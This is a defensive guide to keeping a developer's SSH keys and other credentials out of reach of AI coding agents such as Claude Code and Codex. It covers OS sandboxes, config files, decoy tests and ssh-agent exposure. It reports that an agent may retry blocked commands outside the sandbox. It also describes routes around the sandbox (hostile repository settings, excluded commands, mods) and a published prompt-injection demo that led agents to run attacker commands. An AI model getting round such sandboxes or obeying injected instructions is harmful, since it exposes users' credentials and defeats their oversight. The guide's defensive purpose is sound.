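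*Linux Sandbox (Landlock + seccomp)*, the documentation for another command sandbox, runok, describes hiding a single file by covering it with `/dev/null`, a special file that is always empty. Depending on how a tool sets up the replacement, the command gets either empty contents or "Permission denied". A tool can also remove all permissions from the empty directory that covers `~/.ssh`, so that reading the key fails with "Permission denied" too.

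Bubblewrap can also start with an empty tree and add only the paths that a command needs. Codex does this when its settings restrict reading, adding system directories such as `/usr` and `/etc` and whatever else the settings list. `~/.ssh` is absent, and so is every other credential in Dana's home directory, including any she forgot to put in her inventory. This design is safer but takes more work to set up, because a build fails whenever it needs something that isn't on the list.

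#### What Claude Code's Linux sandbox shows by default

Published descriptions differ on which of these designs Claude Code uses. Apache Magpie describes the empty-tree version, in which bubblewrap attaches only the paths listed as readable and everything else is absent. If that were the default, turning on the sandbox would be enough to hide Dana's key.

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't block reads of ~/.ssh by default. According to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation and settings reference, sandboxed commands can read the entire computer, including credential files, except for certain denied directories. The sandbox is built on an open-source package, sandbox-runtime, whose Linux code mounts the whole root directory and then covers the blocked paths. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an independent audit of release 0.0.65, also lists reading as allowed everywhere by default.

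Magpie's mistake comes from its own settings, which block the entire home directory and reopen only selected paths. With those settings, a command that looks for Dana's cloud credentials gets "No such file or directory", as if bubblewrap had never attached them. Magpie describes this result correctly, but someone who turns on the sandbox without those settings won't get the same protection.

#### Linux: Landlock grants access but can't easily subtract it

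Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets an ordinary process restrict itself, without root privileges or a new set of mounts. The agent program's helper process tells the kernel which kinds of access to control, such as reading files. It then adds rules that each allow some of that access to a file, or to a directory and everything beneath it. Finally, it applies the rules to itself and starts the command, which inherits them. If the command tries a controlled kind of access that no rule allows, the kernel refuses and the command reports "Permission denied".

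Rules that can only grant access suit a policy such as "read the project and the system directories, and nothing else", but are awkward for "read everything except `~/.ssh`". A rule that grants `/home/dana` also grants `/home/dana/.ssh`. To leave out `.ssh`, the program has to grant Dana's other files and directories one by one, then do the same for whatever else is in `/home` and at the top level of the disk. If Dana later makes a new directory in her home, a command that is already running can't read it, because no rule covers it. This is safe, but it can cause confusing errors.

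Codex keeps Landlock mainly as a fallback for systems where bubblewrap doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses policies that mix allowed and blocked paths in ways the fallback can't enforce. Dana's commands would then fail, which is better than running with her key exposed.

#### Windows: a separate account

File permissions didn't help Dana earlier because the agent's commands ran under her own account. The strongest Windows method changes that:

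1. During setup, the agent program creates a local account with few rights.
2. It adds entries to the access lists of the project and other necessary directories, so that this account can use them.
3. It runs the agent's commands under the new account.
4. When a command tries to open `C:\Users\dana\.ssh\id_ed25519`, Windows compares the account with the file's access list, finds nothing that lets it in and returns "Access is denied".

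Builds often need something from Dana's home folder, such as a package cache or a tool's settings. If the agent program gives the new account access to the whole folder, that account can read the key too. Codex handles this with a built-in list of excluded directories. In its published source code, the Windows setup grants read access to the items in the user's home folder one at a time and skips credential directories such as `.ssh`, `.gnupg`, `.aws`, `.azure`, `.kube` and `.docker`. The list can change between versions and includes only the directories its developers thought of, so Dana should compare it with her inventory.

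OpenAI calls the method that uses separate accounts "elevated" sandboxing. The "unelevated" version is a fallback with weaker network limits. It can't enforce some combinations of allowed and blocked paths, and Codex rejects those combinations.

Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows, and Anthropic tells Windows users to run it inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. The sandbox-runtime package has an early Windows version, which combines a separate account with access-list entries, a process identity stripped of some rights and a network filter. Grida found that this version wasn't a drop-in equivalent of the macOS and Linux ones, and advises developers to leave it off until they have built and tested their own support for it.

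| Mechanism | What happens when a command opens the key | Usual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seatbelt | The kernel refuses the call | "Operation not permitted" |
| Bubblewrap, directory covered or left out | The path leads to nothing | "No such file or directory", sometimes "Permission denied" |
| Bubblewrap, single file covered | The command reaches a replacement | Empty contents or "Permission denied" |
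| Landlock | No rule grants the read | "Permission denied" |
| Separate Windows account | The file's access list doesn't admit the account | "Access is denied" |

### One key, four routes

Suppose Dana has told the model to stay out of `~/.ssh`, written a permission rule that denies reading it, and put a read block on the same directory. In Claude Code, an attempt to open `id_ed25519` then meets these obstacles:

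| What tries to open the key | Instruction | Permission rule | Read block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in file tool | Works only if the model obeys | Stops it | Doesn't apply |
| Shell command, such as `cat` | Works only if the model obeys | Unreliable, since it depends on the command's text | Stops it |
| Package's install script | No effect on the script | Can't see the read | Stops it |
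| Local MCP server | No effect on the server's code | Can block requests to the server, but not what the server opens | Doesn't apply |

The read block doesn't apply to the file tool, so Dana needs the permission rule as well, but she may not have to write both. According to Anthropic's settings reference, Claude Code adds every path that a rule denies to the Read tool to the sandbox's own list of blocked paths. If she turns on the sandbox, the permission rule alone therefore covers the first three rows. Claude Code doesn't copy entries in the other direction, so if she writes only the sandbox entry, the file tool can still open the key.

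The instruction and the permission rule both act before the package script runs. The model issues an install command and the program approves it, but neither controls what the script does afterwards. Only the read block still applies when the script tries to open the file.

None of the three reliably stops a local MCP server from reading `~/.ssh`. According to Anthropic's documentation, local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, although Apache Magpie lists an MCP server's child processes among the things the sandbox restricts. Codex's permission profiles don't govern MCP servers either. Dana can remove servers she doesn't trust, or run the agent and its servers in a container or virtual machine.

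The block applies to shell commands only while they run in the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, depending on the settings. If an allow rule matches the command, the retry runs without a prompt. If a transcript shows "Operation not permitted" and then the same command succeeds, Claude probably retried it outside the sandbox.

### When rules overlap

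Dana may want to block reads of `~/.ssh` but keep `~/.ssh/known_hosts` readable. That file holds the public keys of servers she has connected to, and git uses it to check that it has reached the right server. Whether she can make this exception depends on which kind of rule she uses.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask for confirmation, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A deny rule on `~/.ssh` therefore overrides an allow rule on `~/.ssh/known_hosts`, even though the allow rule is more specific.

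The sandbox's path lists follow a different rule, in which the narrower path overrides the broader one. If Dana blocks her home directory and allows `~/projects/shop`, commands can read the shop's code but not her key. If she allows her home directory and blocks `~/.ssh`, commands still can't read the key. But if she blocks `~/.ssh` and something else allows `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, they can. The University of Vermont's guide gives a simpler rule, that allowed paths override blocked ones, which would lead Dana to expect wrongly that commands could read her key in the second case.

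Claude Code combines these lists from several settings files, one of which can come from a repository Dana has cloned. Unless she has turned on a setting that prevents it, a hostile repository could include an exception for a narrower path inside one she blocked in her own settings, making that narrower path readable again.

When entries overlap, Codex also applies the one with the narrower path. OpenAI gives the example of blocking `~/Documents` while allowing writes to `~/Documents/codex`. If two entries name the same path, deny overrides write, and write overrides read.

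Bubblewrap doesn't give narrower rules priority over broader ones. A later mount covers an earlier one at the same place, so the program that calls bubblewrap has to mount things in the right order. If it covered `~/.ssh` and then mounted the whole home directory on top, the key would reappear. Codex's developers fixed a similar bug, in which bubblewrap could expose paths that the rules blocked. Codex now covers the blocked paths after mounting the readable and writable ones.

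### Links and copies

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. Many developers keep their settings in one repository, often called dotfiles, and put links to it in the usual places. If Dana does this, `~/.ssh` might be a link to `~/dotfiles/ssh`, so the key has two paths. A rule that covers only `~/.ssh` could leave the key readable through `~/dotfiles/ssh`.

If `~/.ssh` is a link, Claude Code on macOS also blocks the real location it points to. Anthropic describes this only for macOS, and only for entries that give an exact path rather than a pattern. On Linux, it is safer to list both locations. `ls -ld ~/.ssh` shows whether the directory is a link and where it points.

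A link in the opposite direction, from the project into `~/.ssh`, does less harm. Suppose a file in the project is a link to `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`. If a sandboxed command tries to open it, the kernel follows the link to the real path and blocks the read. For the file tool, the agent program has to follow the link itself before checking the path against its permission rules, because the name in the request looks harmless.

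Copies are a simpler and probably more common problem. A path-based read block protects only what is at the blocked location, so if Dana once copied `id_ed25519` to `~/backup` or an old project, the agent can still read that copy. The same goes for a hard link elsewhere, which is a second name for the same file rather than a pointer to the first name. She should search for extra copies before she trusts the block.

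### Why a pattern may miss new files

Dana's `.env` files are scattered across projects, so she might block them with a pattern such as `**/*.env`, which matches any name ending in `.env` at any depth. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile can contain the pattern itself. The kernel checks a file's path against the pattern when a command tries to open the file, so the pattern also covers files created after the command started.

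Bubblewrap can't block files by pattern, because it has to put something over each blocked path and so needs to know the paths in advance. Windows access lists are attached to particular files and folders. On both systems, the agent program searches for matching files before the sandbox starts and blocks the ones it finds. If a build step later creates a new `.env` file, the running sandbox may not block it. A new search before the next command would find the file, but a development server that runs all afternoon stays in a sandbox with the old list.

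The search can also stop too soon. A large project may contain hundreds of thousands of files, and searching them all delays the start of the sandbox, so Codex has a setting that limits how many levels of directories it searches on Linux and Windows. OpenAI's example uses a limit of 3, which could leave a `.env` file deeper in the project readable. Dana can raise the limit, but the sandbox will start more slowly.

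None of this needs to affect the SSH key, because `~/.ssh` has a fixed location. OpenAI recommends exact paths for directories like this one. Blocking the whole directory is also better than a pattern such as `~/.ssh/id_*`, which would miss a key with an unusual name or one that Dana adds while a command is running.

Small differences in how a path is written can also leave a directory unprotected. In many shells, `~/{.ssh,.aws}` is shorthand for `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. Claude Code's sandbox lists treat braces as ordinary characters, so that entry would cover only a directory literally named `{.ssh,.aws}` and leave the two real ones readable. Even a correct entry can fail because of a bug. Before version 2.1.224, Claude Code mishandled a slash at the end of a directory path, so commands could still read files under a blocked directory if its entry was `~/.ssh/` instead of `~/.ssh`.

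## Setting up the read block and testing it

Dana wants to hide her key from every command the agent runs and to know that the block works. Before she writes any settings, she needs to know what her agent allows by default.

### What agents allow by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off until Dana runs `/sandbox` in a session or sets `sandbox.enabled` to true. Once it is on, commands can write only to the project, a temporary directory and any directories she has added. They can still read almost the whole computer, and Anthropic says Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. Dana could see the sandbox stop a command from writing to her home directory and wrongly conclude that commands can't read it either.

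Codex starts with its sandbox on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access by default and can write only to the workspace, which includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Codex recommends a read-only mode for folders that aren't under version control, but that mode restricts writing and doesn't hide any files. OpenAI describes no default limit on reading, and its example of a profile that limits reading has to explicitly deny access to the whole disk. Dana should assume that Codex can read `~/.ssh` until a test shows otherwise.

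Cursor, Copilot and Gemini CLI have their own defaults, which can change between releases. The decoy test below works with any of them.

### Two ways to choose what to hide

Dana can list the paths she wants to hide, or hide her whole home directory and reopen only what the work needs.

| Policy | What it misses | What it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny named paths, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws` | Credentials she forgot, stray copies, and the files of tools she installs later | Only commands that need the hidden files, such as a `git push` over SSH |
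| Deny the home directory and reopen the project | Secrets in the project, in environment variables and on other drives | Anything else a build uses from the home directory, such as language versions, package caches and git's settings |

The second policy is usually better because its mistakes are easier to notice. If Dana forgets to reopen a directory that the build needs, the build fails and she adds it, but if she forgets to deny a credential under the first policy, it stays readable and no error appears. The Shai-Hulud worm's list of 469 credential locations is much longer than any she is likely to write.

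The second policy takes some patience. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of 30 design decisions in agent programs with a test for each, describes a change to Joshi's own program that hid credential files by location and name. The change passed a security review, but a later check of ordinary work showed that a session started in a subfolder could no longer read the environment file at the top of the repository, and that projects stored in a hidden or synchronised folder had lost access to theirs. Joshi now runs a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change. Dana's set could be running the tests, installing a package and making a commit.

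### A configuration for Claude Code

These settings hide Dana's home directory from commands and reopen the shop's code. They go in `~/.claude/settings.json`.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(.env)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "~/projects/shop/.env"],
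      "allowRead": ["~/projects/shop", "~/.gitconfig"]
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [{ "name": "GITHUB_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" }]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["pypi.org", "files.pythonhosted.org"],
      "strictAllowlist": true
    }
  }
}
```

| Setting | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `permissions.deny` | Stops the built-in file tools from reading these paths. `Read(.env)` covers files with that name at any depth below the current directory |
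| `enabled` | Turns the sandbox on |
| `failIfUnavailable` | Makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | When false, stops Claude from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox |
| `denyRead` | Hides the home directory and the shop's `.env` file from commands |
| `allowRead` | Reopens the project and git's settings file. The `.env` file stays hidden because its path is narrower |
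| `credentials.envVars` | Removes `GITHUB_TOKEN` from the environment that sandboxed commands would otherwise inherit |
| `allowedDomains` | Lists the hosts that commands can reach, here the two that serve Python packages |
| `strictAllowlist` | Refuses every other host without asking |

Dana should have version 2.1.285 or later, because in earlier versions a project's own settings could turn the retry back on.

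Git reads the user's name, email and other settings from `~/.gitconfig`, and Joshi found that hiding this file can make every git command fail. Dana should check that hers contains no token before she lets the agent read it. If she installed Python with a version manager, she may also have to allow reads of that tool's directory, such as `~/.pyenv`.

Hiding `.env` is optional and will make tests that load it fail. Dana can give them a separate file with dummy values. The configuration lists `.env` twice because Reehals (2026), in *Claude Code sandbox*, writes that a `Read` rule does not stop a sandboxed command, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation. The second entry is harmless if Anthropic is right.

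The file tools still follow the weaker policy, because the `Read` rules protect only the paths they name. Dana can't fix this by denying `Read(~/**)`, because that would also cover her project, and an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. Claude Code's `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting makes the file tools refuse any path outside the working directories, and Anthropic says it applies in every permission mode. It also hides the home directory and mounted drives from sandboxed commands, with some exceptions. To let the file tools read another directory while this setting is on, Dana has to add it as a working directory, which also lets sandboxed commands write there. That would be risky for a directory of programs she later runs herself, because a sandboxed command could change them.

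For a repository she doesn't know, Dana can save the same configuration in a separate file and start Claude Code with `--settings` and the file's path. If that file turns off the retry, Claude Code also ignores any repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, which it doesn't do when she turns off the retry in her user settings instead.

### A configuration for Codex

Codex groups its rules into named permission profiles, which OpenAI still labels as beta. This one goes in `~/.codex/config.toml`:

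```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/.gitconfig" = "read"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".env" = "deny"

[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop.network.domains]
"pypi.org" = "allow"
"files.pythonhosted.org" = "allow"
```

The first line selects the profile. The `extends` line builds on Codex's built-in `:workspace` profile, which lets commands write to the project but keeps its `.git` directory read-only, so Dana may prefer to make commits herself. The next block denies reads across the whole disk, then allows them for git's settings and the system files that common tools need. This is stricter than the Claude Code version, which hides only the home directory. The project stays readable because its path is more specific than the root of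 the disk, and the `.env` line blocks that one file inside the project.

Temporary directories also stay accessible because `:workspace` allows them. OpenAI's example blocks them too, which is safer but can break tools that write temporary files.

The last two blocks turn on network access and list the permitted hosts. OpenAI notes that `enabled` doesn't start the filtering proxy by itself, and that a profile without domain rules gives full network access, so Dana should test that Codex blocks connections to a host that isn't on the list. If she doesn't need to install packages during a session, she can set `enabled` to false and leave out the hosts.

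The profile format has no equivalent of Claude Code's `Read` rules. The profile also doesn't cover anything Dana approves to run outside the sandbox.

### Limiting where data can go

The host list protects secrets that the read block misses, such as an API key that someone pasted into a test. Claude Code's list starts empty. Without `strictAllowlist`, the permission mode determines what happens when a command tries to connect to a new host. In Manual mode, Dana gets a prompt. In auto mode, the reviewing model can approve the host for a single command. In the mode that skips all permission prompts, the connection goes through. With `strictAllowlist` on, Claude Code refuses new hosts in every mode.

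Reehals describes an attack demonstration that Mozilla's 0DIN team published in June 2026, using a repository that contained no malicious code. Its Python package failed on first use and displayed an instruction for the agent to run a setup command. That command fetched hidden instructions from a DNS record, which computers normally use to look up addresses, and ran them to give the attacker remote control. 0DIN found Cursor, Copilot and Gemini CLI vulnerable to versions of this attack. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no direct route to the network, so the DNS lookup and the connection back to the attacker would probably have failed.

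Data can still leak through the hosts on the allowed list. Anthropic warns against allowing `github.com` because anyone can have an account there. A malicious script could push Dana's data to the attacker's repository or post it in a public issue. The proxy would allow the connection because the host is permitted, and by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox might also name a permitted host and then reach a different one on the same hosting network (domain fronting).

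Reehals recommends allowing `api.github.com` instead of every GitHub address. This shortens the list but still lets data out, because GitHub's API accepts new issues and files from anyone with a valid token, including one the attacker supplies. The same problem affects npm, whose registry uses one host for both downloading and publishing packages. The two Python hosts in Dana's configuration are a better choice because PyPI accepts package uploads on a different host.

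If the read block is working, Dana can allow GitHub for a session that needs it and accept the risk. `allowedDomains` doesn't limit WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in tool for reading web pages. For untrusted code, Reehals denies WebFetch and web search entirely.

### Testing with a decoy

Dana should never test the block with her real key, because she would have to replace it if the test failed. A text file in the same directory works just as well:

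1. In an ordinary terminal, she creates `~/.ssh/decoy.txt` containing the word `DECOY`, and `control.txt` in the project containing the word `CONTROL`.
2. She saves this script in the project as `read_decoy.py` and runs it from the project directory in the same terminal. It should print both words.

```python
from pathlib import Path
print(Path("control.txt").read_text())
print((Path.home() / ".ssh/decoy.txt").read_text())
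```

3. She starts a new agent session in the project and asks the agent to run the script. It should print `CONTROL`, followed by an error for the decoy.
4. She asks the agent to open the decoy with its built-in file tool, and then with `cat`.
5. She deletes all three files.

The control file shows that the script ran and could read something. Without it, a missing Python installation could look like a successful block. On macOS, the error should end in "Operation not permitted". On Linux, it may be "No such file or directory", in which case Dana should check that the path in the message is correct.

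If the model declines to open the file, that doesn't count as a pass, because the attempt never reached the block. Dana also has to ask Claude to run the script, because commands she types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's own check includes trying to create a file in the home directory, but that tests write access and would fail even if every credential were readable.

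The results show which settings are working. For a decoy in `~/.ssh`, Claude Code should behave as follows:

| Route | Defaults, sandbox off or on | `Read` rule only, sandbox off | Sandbox path rule only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in file tool | Reads the decoy | Claude Code refuses | Reads the decoy | Claude Code refuses |
| Shell command `cat` | Reads the decoy | Claude Code refuses | The operating system refuses | Claude Code refuses |
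| Script | Reads the decoy | Reads the decoy | The operating system refuses | The operating system refuses |
| Helper program, such as a hook or local MCP server | Reads the decoy | Reads the decoy | Reads the decoy | Reads the decoy |

The command in the `cat` row can fail even when the sandbox is off, because Claude Code recognises `cat` and a few similar commands and applies the `Read` rules to them, so the script is the more reliable test of the sandbox.

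The last row fails in every column. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package can start an individual MCP server inside its own sandbox. If a server Dana has wrapped this way has a tool for opening files, she can test it by using that tool to try to read the decoy.

Codex can run the script under a profile without using a model. On macOS the command is `codex sandbox macos --permissions-profile shop python3 read_decoy.py`, and on Linux `linux` replaces `macos`. Dana should then repeat the test in a normal session, because that session may use different settings.

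The same method works for the network and environment variables. The agent should be able to fetch a page from `pypi.org` but not from `example.com`. To check the environment variables, Dana can set `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a dummy value in a terminal, start Claude Code there and ask it to run `printenv GITHUB_TOKEN`, which should print nothing.

### Other names for the same file

A block can pass these tests and still fail when the path is spelled differently. Joshi's catalogue has two sets of tests for this. The first tries three spellings of a hidden path with every tool that accepts a path, in every permission mode, and at least 50 variations on the file's name. From the shop's directory, Dana can ask for the decoy as `~/.ssh/decoy.txt`, by its full path, and as `../../.ssh/decoy.txt`. The block should stop all three requests.

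The rules hide the whole `~/.ssh` directory, so variations in file names matter less there than for `.env`, which is in a directory that Dana has reopened. Joshi's examples of names that rules miss include backup forms such as `.bak`, `copy` and `(1)`. Dana's rules cover `.env` but not `.env.bak` or `.env.local`, so she should add those names or move the files out of the project.

Joshi's second set runs from a shell inside the sandbox. For each hidden path, it tries to:

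- read the file
- rename the file or the directory above it
- move another file into the hidden location, or create one there
- reach the file through a symbolic link or a hard link

Renaming is the most important of these for files in the project, where commands can write. If a command could rename `.env` to `notes.txt`, a rule that covers only the old name would no longer protect it. Dana can test this in a throwaway copy of the project with a fake `.env`, after adding the copy's path to `allowRead` and the fake file's path to `denyRead`. The sandbox should block either the rename or the later read.

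These tests come from one developer's experience with a private program called Crewroom, whose code Joshi hasn't published. Crewroom failed the requirement that login files be hidden from every tool in every mode, which shows how hard it is to block every route to them. The tests don't show how often Claude Code or Codex would fail.

Dana can leave a different kind of decoy in place after the tests. Some security services issue fake credentials, often called canary tokens or honeytokens, that give access to nothing and alert their owner when someone tries to use them. A fake cloud key works well because the cloud provider records each attempt to use it. A fake SSH key won't trigger an alert unless Dana has a server set up to detect its use. These decoys can reveal a theft that the read block failed to prevent, but only after the thief tries to use the credential.

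### When the block isn't working

If the script prints `DECOY`, one of these problems is the likely cause. The relative path in the fourth row instead hides too much.

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sandbox didn't start | `/sandbox` shows only a Dependencies tab, or every test reads the decoy | Install the missing package and set `failIfUnavailable` |
| Claude retried the command outside the sandbox | The first attempt fails and the second succeeds, sometimes after a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false |
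| An exclusion covers the command | The command succeeds on its first attempt while others fail | Remove or narrow the entry in `excludedCommands` |
| A relative path points to the wrong place | Commands can't read the project's own code | Write the full path, or move the setting to the project's settings file |
| A `Read` rule starts with a single slash | The script fails, but the file tool reads the decoy | Start the path with `~/` or `//` |
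| Claude Code is running directly on Windows | Every command reads the decoy | Run it inside WSL2 |
| Codex is using older settings | The `codex sandbox` test passes, but a normal session reads the decoy | Remove `sandbox_mode` from the configuration |

On Linux, the sandbox needs bubblewrap and the networking tool socat. Ubuntu 24.04 and later can block bubblewrap even after Dana installs it. If `sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` prints 1, she has to add a small system profile that lets bubblewrap run. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the full profile. Without `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code would run her commands unsandboxed if the sandbox couldn't start.

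If Dana wants to keep the retry for tools that fail in the sandbox, she can add an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`. Claude Code will then prompt her before each retry of a shell command, even in auto mode or when an allow rule covers the command.

Excluded commands still run outside the sandbox when the retry is turned off. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* suggests settings that hide the home directory and turn off the retry, but also exclude every command that starts with `git`. One of git's options can make it run another program outside the sandbox, though Claude Code still applies its usual permission checks. An excluded `docker` command can mount Dana's home directory in a container and read her key there. Excluding a script inside the project is just as risky, because Claude can edit the script and then run it with full access.

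The relative-path mistake usually involves an `allowRead` entry of `.`, which means the project in a project's `.claude/settings.json`. In `~/.claude/settings.json`, the same entry means `~/.claude`, so the project stays hidden. `Read` rules treat paths differently. A rule for `/Users/dana/.ssh/**` in Dana's user settings refers to a nonexistent directory inside `~/.claude`, so it doesn't protect her SSH keys.

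WSL2 gives Windows users the Linux sandbox, but `~` there means the Linux home directory. Dana's Windows files, including any keys in `C:\Users\dana\.ssh`, appear under `/mnt/c`, and she has to deny that path separately. A sandboxed command may also be able to start Windows programs, which run outside the sandbox. To prevent this, she needs to install the optional seccomp filter. The Dependencies tab in `/sandbox` shows if it is missing.

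Codex ignores the profile in `default_permissions` if any configuration file it loads contains a `sandbox_mode` line, or if you pass `--sandbox` on the command line. Many older guides recommend one or the other.

A mod is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code. On a personal machine with no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a request that Dana's deny rule would refuse. She should repeat the decoy test after installing a mod and after any update to the agent.

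### What administrators can lock

A company can deliver managed settings for Claude Code that developers can't override. The University of Vermont recommends a managed deny rule for any path Claude should never touch, because users can't re-allow that path. For on-or-off settings such as `enabled` and `failIfUnavailable`, the managed value always overrides the developer's.

Lists are weaker because a developer can still add an `allowRead` entry that makes part of `~/.ssh` readable again. Administrators can prevent this with `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` does the same for hosts. If the company's settings include any filesystem rules, developers also can't turn off the filesystem part of the sandbox.

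There is no such lock for `excludedCommands` in a developer's own settings, so a developer who finds the sandbox inconvenient can still exclude `docker *` or `git *` from it. But if managed settings turn off the retry, Claude Code ignores exclusions set in a repository's files, so a hostile project can't add its own. Developers can also type commands at the `!` prompt, but that gives them no more access than an ordinary terminal.

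For Codex, administrators can define profiles and list the permitted ones under `allowed_permission_profiles` in a managed file, `requirements.toml`. Codex then refuses every profile that isn't on the list, including its built-in full-access profile and any that later versions add. OpenAI tells companies to remove the older sandbox settings before deploying such a list.

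## Using git over SSH when the agent cannot read the key

The read block hides Dana's key from every command in the sandbox, including `git push`. Her repository's address, `git@github.com:dana/shop.git`, makes Git run `ssh` to log in with that key. With `~/.ssh` hidden, `ssh` can't open the key, its settings file or the list of known servers, so `git fetch` and `git push` can fail. `git diff` and an ordinary `git commit` still work because they don't log in anywhere.

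### What fails in Claude Code's sandbox

According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026, Claude Code sends git's SSH connection through its filtering proxy, with results that vary by operating system. On macOS, the connection can't authenticate to the proxy, so fetching, pulling and pushing over SSH fail even if Dana has allowed `github.com` and made her key readable again.

On Linux and WSL2, these commands work if Dana has allowed the host on port 22, any company proxy lets that port through, and `ssh` can read the key file. The read block prevents `ssh` from reading that file. The obvious alternative is ssh-agent, but the sandbox can also block the Unix socket it uses to receive requests. A Unix socket is a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange data.

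The error messages often point to the wrong cause. Most of the ones below come from Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This proxy requires authentication" or "Could not resolve hostname" | `ssh` can't get through the sandbox's proxy | Switch to HTTPS, or run the git command outside the sandbox |
| "Host key verification failed" | The block hides `~/.ssh/known_hosts` | Allow reads of that one file |
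| "Permission denied (publickey)" | `ssh` has no key it can use | Choose one of the four arrangements at the end of this section |
| "Error connecting to agent: Operation not permitted" | The sandbox blocks ssh-agent's socket | Usually, leave it blocked |
| "Couldn't load public key" during a commit | Git signs commits with an SSH key, and the block hides the public half | Let Dana sign the commit herself |
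| Git hangs without an error | A hardware key is waiting for a touch | Touch it within about 15 seconds, if Dana started the command |
| "unable to unlink old" during a merge or checkout | Git is trying to replace a file that the sandbox protects from changes | Run the command in an ordinary terminal |

### An SSH login, step by step

Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol*, define how a client logs in with a key. When Dana pushes and ssh-agent holds her key, the login goes like this:

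1. `ssh` connects to GitHub, and the two sides agree on encryption keys. GitHub proves its identity with its own host key, which `ssh` checks against `known_hosts`. Both sides also compute a session identifier, a value unique to this connection.
2. `ssh` sends a user name and Dana's public key, and asks whether GitHub would accept that key. The user name is always `git`, so GitHub recognises Dana by the key.
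3. If GitHub accepts the key, `ssh` puts together the data to sign, which includes the session identifier, the user name and the public key.
4. `ssh` sends this data to ssh-agent and names the key it wants to use.
5. ssh-agent signs the data with the private key and returns only the signature.
6. `ssh` forwards the signature to GitHub, which checks it against the public key and logs Dana in.

The session identifier serves as the challenge. It is different for every connection, so nobody can reuse an old signature to log in. Without ssh-agent, `ssh` would read the key file and create the signature itself.

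### What a process can do with the socket

ssh-agent accepts requests such as listing, adding and removing keys, and signing data, but none of its requests returns a private key. Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, the standard for these requests, is designed mainly to stop an attacker who can reach ssh-agent from copying the keys. According to the standard, the attacker may still be able to use the keys, because contacting ssh-agent is usually enough to get a signature.

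A malicious test script that can reach the socket can therefore log in as Dana wherever her key works, while the socket is open and the key is loaded. Keys stay loaded "forever" by default, according to OpenBSD's *ssh-agent* manual, which in practice means until Dana removes the key or ssh-agent stops.

A process with access to the socket can relay signing requests for a login started on a machine other than Dana's laptop. SSH's agent forwarding feature does this legitimately, to let a remote server use the keys on a laptop. Blocking connections from the sandbox to the shop's server is therefore not enough if a malicious command can reach both the socket and some other host.

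Some isolation tools expose the ssh-agent socket on purpose. Docker's sandboxes, for example, forward the host's ssh-agent, according to Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes*. A coding agent in one of these sandboxes may be able to log in as Dana even with no key file to read.

### Where the socket is

Until October 2025, ssh-agent normally put its socket in `/tmp`, which many sandboxes leave open because programs need somewhere to write temporary files. OpenSSH's *release 10.1* (2025) moved it to `~/.ssh/agent` so that a process with access to `/tmp` wouldn't automatically be able to use the keys. Blocking reads of `~/.ssh` now hides the socket along with the key files, but only if ssh-agent uses the new default location.

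| What provides ssh-agent | Usual socket location | Does a block on `~/.ssh` hide it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSSH 10.1 or later, started directly | `~/.ssh/agent` | Yes |
| An older OpenSSH, or a newer one started with `-T` | A temporary directory, such as `/tmp` | No |
| Debian's systemd service | `/run/user/1000/openssh_agent` | No |
| GNOME Keyring | `/run/user/1000/keyring/ssh` | No |
| macOS | `/private/tmp/com.apple.launchd.*/Listeners` | No |
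| 1Password on macOS | `~/Library/Group Containers` | No, but a block on the whole home directory does |

The number 1000 is Dana's user ID. The Debian row comes from the service settings shown in a mailing-list message (Debian, 2025). A Debian user could install the latest OpenSSH, block `~/.ssh` and still leave the socket exposed.

Claude Code has a second barrier. On macOS, its sandbox blocks connections to Unix sockets that Dana hasn't listed in `allowUnixSockets`. On Linux, the optional seccomp filter stops commands from creating any Unix sockets. Without that filter, a command can connect to any socket whose path is visible inside the sandbox, including the ones in `/run/user`.

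To test this, Dana can run `ssh-add -l` in an ordinary terminal, where it should list her key, and then ask the agent to run the same command. If the agent's command lists the key too, sandboxed commands can request signatures. If it fails, the socket may still be reachable, because `ssh-add` finds the socket through the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` and fails when that variable is missing. She should check that `printenv SSH_AUTH_SOCK` prints the same path in both places. Removing the variable doesn't protect the key, since a malicious program can look for the socket in the usual locations.

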